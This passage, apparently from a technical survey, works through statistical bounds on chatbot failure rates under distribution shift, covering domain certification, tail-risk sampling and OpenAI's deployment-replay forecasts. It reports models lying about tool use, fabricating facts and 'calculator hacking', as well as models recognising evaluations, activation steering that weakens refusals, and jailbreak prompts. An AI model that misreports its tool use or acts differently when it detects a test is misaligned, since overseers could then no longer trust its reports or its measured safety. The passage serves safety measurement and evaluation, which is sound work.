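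Domain-adversarial training, which Ajakan and colleagues helped introduce, aims to classify source examples correctly and to make the domains look alike. These two goals correspond to the first two terms of the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. The method can fail because it ignores the third term, λ.

Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, tested whether the divergence term is informative by checking whether larger divergences went with larger gaps between source and target error. They trained more than 12,000 models on images and text and estimated two divergences for pairs of source and target: the HΔH-divergence and one that considers only disagreements with the model in question. They measured the relationship by rank correlation, where 1 would mean that the divergences ordered the gaps perfectly and 0 that they did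 not order them at all.

| Data | HΔH-divergence | Model-specific divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Text: relations between sentences | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Text: Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| Images: digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Images: objects and drawings | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Over all the data, a general statistic for detecting shift reached only 0.29, so the theory did lead to a better measure. But the results differ greatly between rows, and the HΔH-divergence had no predictive value on Amazon reviews, a classic test case for the field. Sicilia and colleagues also estimated the smallest combined error on the two samples and found it close to zero in most cases, which supports the common assumption that λ is small. In their digit experiments with domain-adversarial training, however, the training reduced the divergence least in the models for which that assumption looked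 safest.

Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments showed that the same training makes the critic's bound fail more often. A small divergence is therefore weaker evidence when engineers have trained the model to reduce it.

A correlation like 0.58 could help the chatbot's operator choose which of two test sets to expand, if it carries over from small classifiers to a chatbot's failures. It does not set an upper limit on the failure rate with either set.

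## Guarantees when both distributions are language models

Updating the chatbot's model changes its answers but not the prompts users send, at least on the first turn. Most of the problems so far have come from not knowing the density ratio between test prompts and users' prompts, but the operator can calculate the density ratio between the old and new models' answers.

### The ratio for a single answer

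Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the old model gives answer $y$ in context $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the new model. A language model computes the probability of every token it could write next, so the density ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its $N$ tokens:

$$\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{N}\frac{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

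where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. To get it, the operator runs the context and the answer through both models and reads off the probabilities. This takes no classifier and no sample of users. The two models need the same vocabulary, and the calculation has to use the chatbot's actual sampling settings, because discarding unlikely tokens, for example, changes the probabilities of the rest.

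An operator can use these ratios as importance weights to estimate the new model's failure rate from old answers that have already been judged. For long answers, however, the weights can vary too much for the estimate to be useful.

Even this ratio is exact only for the software used to compute the probabilities. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) loaded identical parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base into two programs, one for generating text and one for training. The programs gave different token probabilities, and the ratio between these probabilities was highly volatile for rare tokens. An operator should therefore take the probabilities from the software that will serve the answers.

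### From a divergence to a failure rate

By the simplest transfer bound, an update can change the failure rate on fixed prompts by at most the average total variation distance between the two models' answers. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the average KL divergence per answer. Even at a divergence of only 0.01 nats, this limit is $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.071$, so the failure rate could rise by 7.1 percentage points. The chatbot that failed 0.1% of the time could fail 7.2% of the time after the update.

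Pinsker's inequality is wasteful when failures are rare. A better bound comes from sorting the answers into two groups, failures and everything else. Merging outcomes never raises a KL divergence, so if the old model fails at rate $b$ and the new one at rate $a$,

$$a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \le \mathrm{KL}(q\|p).$$

The left side is the binary KL divergence, which is jointly convex in $a$ and $b$, so the inequality also holds for failure rates and divergences averaged over prompts. The largest $a$ that satisfies it is the upper limit on the new failure rate.

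| KL(new‖old) per answer | Old rate 0.1%, Pinsker | Old rate 0.1%, binary KL | Old rate one in a million, binary KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 nats | 0.8% | 0.15% | 0.004% |
| 0.01 nats | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 1 nat | 71% | 22% | 9.5% |

If the new model's divergence from the old one is 0.01 nats, a failure rate of one in a million could rise to about 1.6 in a thousand. No tighter limit follows from the divergence and the old failure rate alone. A new model that makes every failing answer about 1,570 times as likely, and scales all the others down slightly to compensate, has exactly this divergence from the old one.

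The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. If the operator knows only that KL(old‖new) is 0.01 nats, the failure rate could rise from one in a million to 1%, about six times the maximum possible if KL(new‖old) were 0.01 nats instead. KL(old‖new) averages over the old model's answers, which almost never include failures, so a large increase in the probability of failure barely affects it.

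To guarantee that a 0.1% failure rate will not more than double, KL(new‖old) has to be below about 0.0004 nats per answer. For a one-in-a-million failure rate, it has to be below about 0.0000004. Any update that noticeably changes the chatbot's style will exceed both limits. The KL also has to be averaged over users' prompts, because an update can change the answers to those prompts while barely changing the answers to test prompts.

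An operator who can sample the new model can also judge its answers directly, and 10,000 answers without a failure would bound the failure rate at 0.03%. The divergence bound is still somewhat useful because it holds for every possible judge at once. It covers kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for, provided that somebody knows, or is willing to assume, how rare they were under the old model.

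### Estimating the divergence

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. The usual estimate is the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities over answers sampled from one of them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this average is right in expectation but very noisy, and that it can be negative although the true divergence never is.

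For example, 1,000 answers sampled from the model that makes failures 1,570 times as likely have a 21% chance of including no failure. Such a sample contains only answers that are slightly less likely than under the original model, so the estimated KL divergence is −0.0016 nats, when the true value is 0.01.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by replacing the log ratio for each token in a sampled answer with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. Their estimate is never negative, is still correct in expectation, and never has higher variance than the usual one. In tests on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews, it was the most stable of the estimators they compared.

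If failing answers begin with a particular word, the new estimate detects the change at the first position of every sample. But if the models differ only after an opening that occurs once in 10,000 answers, a set of 1,000 samples will miss the difference about 90% of the time.

The sampling error in a KL estimate is hard to limit because a log ratio has no maximum. TV is easier, since

$$\mathrm{TV} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-q(y\mid x)/p(y\mid x)\big)\big],$$

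and the quantity being averaged always lies between 0 and 1. With 10,000 independent answers from the old model's logs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true TV at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured average, with 95% confidence. An operator who measured 2% could therefore guarantee a failure rate of at most 3.3% on prompts like those in the log. The known ratios thus give an upper limit on the distance, where a classifier of prompts gave only a lower one.

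### Bounds on the training objective

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning have a related problem. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The answers often come from a slightly different model than the one in training, either because training has moved on or because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate differently. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in models that route each token to a few specialized subnetworks. A rounding difference can change the route and lower a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

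Let $\rho_t$ be the new model's probability for the $t$-th token divided by the old model's, and let $R$ be the reward, between 0 and 1. The true gain in average reward is $\mathbb{E}_p[R(\prod\rho_t - 1)]$. Training maximizes a simpler surrogate, $\mathbb{E}_p[R\sum(\rho_t-1)]$, which is accurate when the models are very close but can differ greatly from the true gain for long answers. If all 4,096 tokens of an answer have a ratio of 1.001, the product minus 1 is 59, but the sum is only 4.1.

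The classical bound on the surrogate's error considers each token in turn. The error there is at most four times the product of two distances, one between the models' next-token distributions and one between the distributions of the text so far. If the first distance is never above $\epsilon$, the second is at most $(t-1)\epsilon$. Adding up the tokens and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

$$|\text{error}| \le 2N(N-1)\,\epsilon^2 \le N(N-1)\,\delta,$$

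where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence at any token. Qi and colleagues derive a bound that grows in the same way. For 4,096 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001, it comes to 1,677, although the maximum reward is 1.

Li and colleagues tighten the second distance, which grows more slowly than $(t-1)\epsilon$. One of their bounds applies Pinsker's inequality to the text so far and gives 35. Another uses the KL divergence $D$ of the whole answer:

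$$|\text{error}| \le 2N\sqrt{\delta D}.$$

With $D = 0.01$, the bound is 8.2. If the engineers also know the corresponding total variation distances, and these are somewhat smaller than Pinsker's inequality allows, the bound falls to 4.1.

The last two figures assume that most tokens diverge far less than the worst one. If each of the 4,096 tokens diverged by 0.0001 nats, $D$ would be 0.41 instead of 0.01, and the best KL bound would be 35.

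The paper describes its guarantees as non-vacuous, but 4.1 is above the maximum reward. To prove that training has improved the model, the surrogate has to predict a gain larger than the bound on its error, and no real gain can exceed 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the classical bound falls below 1 for answers of up to about 100 tokens, the 8.2 bound for answers under 500, and the 4.1 bound for answers under 1,000. At 4,096 tokens and $D = 0.01$, the KL version falls below 1 only if $\delta$ is below 0.0000015. A second bound from Qi and colleagues, which uses average distances instead of the largest one, falls below 1 when the per-token TVs sum to less than 0.25, an average of 0.00006 per token over 4,096 tokens.

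If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, Pinsker's inequality still limits the change in the failure rate to 7 percentage points when $D$ is 0.01. Under the same assumptions, the surrogate can be off by 8.2 because it is only a crude estimate of the true gain. The 7-point limit is useful to the operator, who only needs to know that the new model is not much worse, but it doesn't give the engineers the proof they want that the model is better.

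The method in the paper's title discards a whole answer from training if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The proof requires the divergence to stay within that threshold in every context the model could reach, including those that never came up. If it does, the method discards nothing. A high share of discarded answers shows that the requirement fails, while a low share is only evidence that it holds.

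In experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, discarding answers kept training stable. One version used a threshold of 0.05, 500 times the $\delta$ in the worked example, which raises the bound from 35 to about 2,600. The method seems useful for training, but the bound does not explain why.

### Capping the ratio

A KL divergence is an average, so a few answers can become vastly more likely without raising it much. An operator who caps the ratio for every answer gets a much stronger guarantee. If no answer is more than $\beta$ times as likely under the new model as under the old one, adding up the failing answers gives

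$$R_{\text{new}} \le \beta\,R_{\text{old}}.$$

With a cap of 3 on the density ratio, a 0.1% failure rate can rise to at most 0.3%, and a rate of one in a million to at most three in a million. The cap also limits the KL divergence to $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ nats, but that KL limit alone would allow the 0.1% rate to rise to 24%.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use judged answers from a safe old model to choose the cap. A low cap keeps the chatbot close to the old model, and a high one lets it behave like the new one. They estimate the failure rate at each cap by importance weighting. Starting from the lowest cap, they stop before the first one whose estimate, plus a safety margin, exceeds the permitted rate. Simply taking the highest cap that looks safe would favor caps whose estimates happen to be too low. Software enforces the chosen cap by rejection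 sampling, drawing candidate answers and discarding some so that the rest follow the capped distribution.

The expected loss provably stays within the user's limit for a finite sample, provided that the way the data determine the cap satisfies a stability condition. The expectation averages over the random choice of calibration data as well as the new answer, so an operator with a particular calibration set could still have an expected loss above the limit. The guarantee also assumes that prompts keep coming from the same distribution.

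### Domain certification

That last assumption is unnecessary if the other model in the ratio isn't given the prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots that should stay on one topic, such as medicine. It pairs a capable general model, $L$, with a small guide model, $G$, trained only on text from that topic. The guide assigns each answer $y$ a probability $G(y)$ that does not depend on the question.

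Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

1. Draw an answer $y$ from the general model.
2. Return it if $\log_2\big(L(y\mid x)/G(y)\big)$ is at most $kN$, where $N$ is the answer's length in tokens and $k$ is a threshold the operator chooses.
3. Otherwise draw again, up to $r$ times in total, and then refuse.

An answer can get through only if $L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN}G(y)$, and it has at most $r$ chances. The probability that the whole system, $M$, returns it is therefore

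$$M(y\mid x) \le r\,2^{kN}\,G(y) \quad\text{for every prompt } x.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so the bound holds for test prompts, users' prompts and prompts designed to break the system, however common each kind is.

For example, suppose the general model gives each token of its answers a probability of 0.1. The guide gives 0.05 to tokens of medical answers and 0.01 to tokens of answers about tax fraud. The ratio of the general model's probability to the guide's is then 2 per token for medicine and 10 for tax fraud, so with a threshold of 4 ($k = 2$) the system accepts the medical answers and rejects the ones about tax fraud. For a 20-token answer about tax fraud and a single try, the bound is $(4 \times 0.01)^{20}$, or about $10^{-28}$. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the general model more likely to write this answer, the ratio rises and the system still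 rejects it.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set the threshold so that it rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three cases, the bound was below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic texts. For the medical questions, they used Llama-3-8B with a 184-million-parameter guide and took off-topic answers from a general question-answering dataset. For the median off-topic answer, the bound was about $10^{24}$ times lower than the general model's probability of giving that answer to an ordinary prompt.

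Tighter limits mean more refusals. To get a bound of at most $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic answer in the dataset, the medical system had to reject 15% of the on-topic answers, which also came from a dataset rather than from the model. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when a question counted as correct only if the system also accepted the written answer at the $10^{-5}$ limit, and to 47.7% at $10^{-10}$. Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the false refusals at most thresholds but multiplied the bound by five.

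The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic answer separately, not the total probability of going off topic. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a system that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one bad answer a year. That limit allows a single off-topic answer to occur about 0.3 times a year. For a list of 1,000 such answers, it allows about 315 occurrences a year, and the number of possible off-topic answers is many orders of magnitude larger than 1,000.

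Adding up the bounds over all off-topic answers would bound the total probability of an off-topic answer, but Emde and colleagues consider that sum intractable, and it would probably also be vacuous. The threshold that best separated medical from other answers was $k = 5.35$. For 20-token answers, $2^{kN}$ is about $10^{32}$, so the sum is below 1 only if the guide gives all off-topic answers of that length a combined probability below $10^{-32}$. No one could establish that for a neural network that gives every token nonzero probability.

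Because the guide doesn't see the prompt, the certificate also doesn't ensure that an answer fits the question. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, so a tax chatbot could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide may also fail to distinguish a correct sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so a certificate that can keep a medical chatbot from explaining tax fraud cannot keep it from recommending the wrong dose.

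*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the guide with several full-sized models. Its algorithm compares the probabilities that the models give to an output, and either returns an output or abstains. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which ones those are. Picking one of five models at random would not achieve this, because a single model that always failed would produce a 20% failure rate. The safe models have to overlap, meaning that they give reasonable probability to some of the same outputs. This could be difficult for long answers, because two good models may rarely write the same one.

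### Measuring rare failures on a fixed prompt

Known ratios can also reduce the number of samples needed to measure a failure rate. If a model almost always refuses a harmful request but may still comply once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing no failure at all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling as engineers normally do, drawing samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

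Activation steering produces the unsafe version by changing the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. It weakens refusals by partly removing the direction in which activations differ between harmful and harmless requests.

Two changes to the sampler together bound the weights. At each token, the sampler can mix the unsafe model's probabilities with the original's. If the original has a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, no token can contribute a factor above $1/\alpha$. The sampler can also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, so that every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1. With an equal mixture and a switch after five tokens, no weight exceeds $2^5 = 32$, however long the answer is. The switch works because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses.

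The experiments tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another model judged the answers, and some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one failure for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never failed.

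Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples most where the behavior was rarest. The comparison covers only requests for which plain sampling had found a failure. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too low to check with 10,000 plain samples.

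An estimate can be far too low if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version does not. Suppose that 10,000 samples contain no failures of a certain kind. If the samples came from the original model, its rate of that failure is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If they came from an unsafe version with weights of up to 32, the upper limit on the original model's rate is 32 times higher, about 1%. Importance sampling is therefore more efficient for measuring failures that steering brings out, but worse for ruling out other failures. Drawing half the samples from the original model would largely solve this problem, because no weight could then exceed 2.

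The results are also specific to the wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, and the failure probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 was estimated to give a harmful answer about once in a million times. With the worst rewording, the probability was 19%.

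They then tried to predict the worst case among new prompts. If a share $F$ of prompts have a failure probability below some level, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1-F^n$. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the level, the chance is 63% for 1,000 new prompts. They estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. The split was random, however, so both parts came from the same distribution. To use this method on a public chatbot, the operator would need a random sample of users' prompts.

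The method requires access to the model's weights. The experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to longer conversations, in which a second model plays the user. The ratios for the chatbot's answers would still be exact, but the estimate would describe conversations with the simulated user, whose messages may differ from those of real people.

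## Sampling the deployment distribution instead of bounding the shift

An operator who has a random sample of real users' prompts doesn't need simulated users, divergences or density ratios. The operator runs the chatbot on the sampled prompts, and the judge counts the failures. The only remaining uncertainty comes from the size of the sample.

### The exact limit

If the prompts are independent draws, the number of failures $k$ among $n$ prompts follows a binomial distribution. The exact upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

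$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain note in *Bound to Disagree* (2026) that this limit is the tightest possible because it computes the worst case exactly. For the chatbot's 10 failures in 10,000 test prompts, the limit is 0.17%, compared with 0.2% from the binary KL inequality.

The 0.17% limit is correct for test prompts but too low for user prompts, on which the chatbot's true failure rate is 1%. If the operator samples 10,000 user prompts instead, the judge will find about 100 failures, which gives a limit of 1.2%. The best guarantee so far for this chatbot was 2.6%, and it required 10,000 test prompts and the exact density ratios. A sample of 300 user prompts with the expected three failures gives the same limit.

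When there are no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $p \approx \ln 20/n \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three, which gives the earlier limit of 0.03% for 10,000 answers without a failure.

The draws have to be independent. Picking 10,000 messages at random from a month's log satisfies this for claims about that month. Ten messages from each of 1,000 users are not independent draws, because one person's messages resemble each other. The usual correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$ for groups of $m$ items with correlation $\rho$ (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 messages count as about 5,300 independent ones. The correction is an approximation based on variance, so the exact limit no longer applies.

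The estimate also depends on whether the operator counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is a disclosure about Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that the judge rated worse than a refusal. The 95% interval for that share is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, and the disclosure doesn't include the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were bad, which is the rate that matters to users.

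### Clean tests and rare failures

Many safety tests find no failures, and Kaur calculates how much evidence such a result provides. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table gives the chance that a model passes a test of that size without a failure, for several true failure rates on prompts of that kind. The last column compares the hypothesis that the model fails at the stated rate with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate.

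| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A clean result on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds of a rate of $p$ against a rate of $p/2$ by $[(1-p)/(1-p/2)]^n$. When $p$ is 0.1% and $n$ is 520, this factor is 0.77, so someone who began by giving each rate a 50% chance should still give the higher one about 44%. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

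Kaur concludes that null results cannot certify harms this rare and that other evidence is needed. That conclusion depends on requiring a test to distinguish a rate from half that rate, which is a demanding standard. The rule of three still holds, so 100,000 prompts without a failure put the rate below 0.003%. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm. For a chatbot that receives a million such requests a day, a rate of 0.003% allows up to 30 failures daily.

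All of this applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. Kaur notes that, as with the even and odd numbers, a clean result there places no limit on behavior in deployment without an assumption that links the two distributions.

### Replaying real conversations

Before launch, the new model has no users to sample. The operator could release it to a random few, but then real people would be exposed to its failures. If an older model is already in service, the operator can instead test the new model on the older model's conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They sampled user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to and including that message, and had the candidate model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answer for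 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content, made-up facts and lies about using tools.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It excludes users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Because it excludes attached files, it would also miss the scanned documents that the chatbot's test lacked.

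For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on April 20. This was after the release, but the revised forecasts were still blind because no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
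|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecasts rates of model behaviors per 100,000 answers. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast rate for that behavior was too low by a factor of 21.

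Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the study's main registered hypothesis failed. Eleven categories had rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of them. This subset favors the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change was bound to be wrong, and nobody knows in advance which those will be.

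A second comparison used OpenAI's established tests, which were built from past prompts that had led to misbehavior. Over the three forecast releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the established tests predicted seven. This is better evidence for the method, because the no-change assumption can't predict whether a rate will rise or fall.

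### Accuracy without a guarantee

Williams and colleagues also measured how much the change in prompts mattered by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and on conversations from its own deployment. The two sets of rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. The larger forecast errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can reduce.

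A factor of 2.5 is far less than the general theory allows. Even if the total variation distance between the two sets of conversations were 0.01, the simplest transfer bound would allow a behavior's rate to rise from 10 to 1,010 per 100,000, a factor of 101. For these 20 behaviors and two releases, the actual shift changed the rates much less than the worst case would have.

This is evidence of accuracy, but it does not bound the error of the next forecast. Even if the next release were exchangeable with the three already forecast, its worst error would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the four, so it would have a one-in-four chance of being the largest. A release that gives the model new abilities is not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

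The study's closest result to a guarantee concerns new kinds of misbehavior. An automated audit of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release found none. If the audit detects any new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and at most ten new kinds exist, then with 95% confidence none of them occurs in more than about 0.003% of conversations. The evidence for the first assumption is thin, consisting only of calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1 and which the audit would have caught before release.

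OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, and simulations are likely to miss much rarer behaviors. For example, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Replaying real conversations also removes most of the cues that make a test recognizable. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It labeled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as evaluations in each of six groups of conventional tests, including coding problems and tests for scheming.

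The total variation distance between real conversations and each group of conventional tests is therefore at least 0.93. For real and simulated conversations, the same detector gives a lower bound of only 0.003.

A better detector might find more. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations in this experiment, whereas a new model has to continue conversations that a different model began. *EvalDetectBench* (Li et al.) found that replayed conversations keep traces of the original model.

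The models' written reasoning showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained references to being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of the scheming tests.

### Tools and outsiders

Replaying is harder when the model acts on other systems. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

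Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it which was real. With little context given to the simulator, the third model chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. That share rose to 49.5%, where 50% would be chance, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only network access.

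That result shows that this particular judge could not tell simulated sessions from real ones. Misbehavior rates are a more direct check, and GPT-5.4's were close in the two settings.

Outside researchers cannot access private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024. Across five models, 95% of their predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in OpenAI's production data. In a related experiment by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

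WildChat's conversations are old and short. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, although such ratios can become very large when a category has very few observed failures. An outsider can use the method to compare models on ordinary chat but has little basis for applying it to agents.

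### The shift that remains

A replay samples the prompts that people sent to the old model. Suppose the operator replays 10,000 of these conversations with the new model and finds 10 failures. The exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, 0.17%, holds for the new model on the old conversations. To extend it to future conversations, the operator would have to add the total variation distance between the distributions of old and future conversations, which nobody can calculate.

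Part of that distance exists because school terms, news events and new products change what people ask over time. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations, which reduces the distance but doesn't eliminate it.

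People also change their requests in response to the new model. If it writes better code, they will give it larger programs, including some they would never have tried with its predecessor. Even a recent log from the old model cannot contain these requests.

The replay stops after one answer in each conversation. Suppose the new model agrees with users slightly more often than the old one. Each answer may look harmless, but over 20 turns some users may talk the model into something the old one would have refused at the third turn. The old model's logs don't contain those later turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns. This is somewhat reassuring for the behaviors they tracked, but generating later turns requires a simulated user, who may not push the model as a real user would.

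Attackers are a harder problem because they search for failures. Suppose a prompt that defeats the chatbot's safeguards occurs once in 100 million old messages. Replaying a million of those conversations will almost certainly miss it. If someone posts the prompt on a popular forum, it could make up one in 1,000 messages the next day and raise the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Kaur's analysis suggests that counting a whole red-team campaign as one trial is a better way to gather evidence about attackers. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models,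 its failure cuts the odds by only a third. An operator can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on models known to be unsafe. The rate against acceptable models is harder to establish, and both rates may change when attackers invent new techniques.

Finally, a product can gain uses that did not exist when the log was made. If the operator connects the chatbot to customers' email, the old conversations don't show how it handles a malicious message. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to such a step change.

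### Certificates from the training data

The exact limit requires examples that played no part in building the system. When labeled examples are scarce, developers would rather use all of them for training and still get a guarantee. Compression bounds allow this, at the price of a penalty for the amount of information that training could have stored. If the trained model compresses to $C$ bits and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the penalty for $m$ examples is roughly

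$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}}.$$

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first informative bounds of this type for language models in practical use. Earlier bounds counted whole documents as examples and worked only for compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues instead counted the far more numerous tokens, and handled the dependence between them with an inequality for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones.

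With 1.2 trillion tokens and two bits per parameter, the penalty is about 6 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The resulting upper bounds on the error rate of the model's top next-token guess were 47.5% for LLaMA2-7B and 58.3% for LLaMA2-70B. Random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time.

A wrong guess about the next token is usually harmless, since many sentences can continue in several good ways. The bound also averages over the contexts in the data and treats only the next token as newly drawn. It therefore does not cover the new contexts that matter to a chatbot's operator, even when they come from the same source as the data.

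Later work bounds quantities closer to what an operator needs. In the hate-speech bounds of Madras and colleagues, the penalty depends on the probability a language model assigns to the prompt. The best limit on error was 46.8%, for the short prompt "Is this hate speech?". A long prompt optimized by the search for accuracy alone had a limit of 163%, although its test error was 14.1%. Madras and colleagues concede that even the best limit may be too high to be useful. If 160 fresh examples had shown the same error rate as their test, about 11.2%, the exact binomial limit at their 90% confidence level would have been about 15%.

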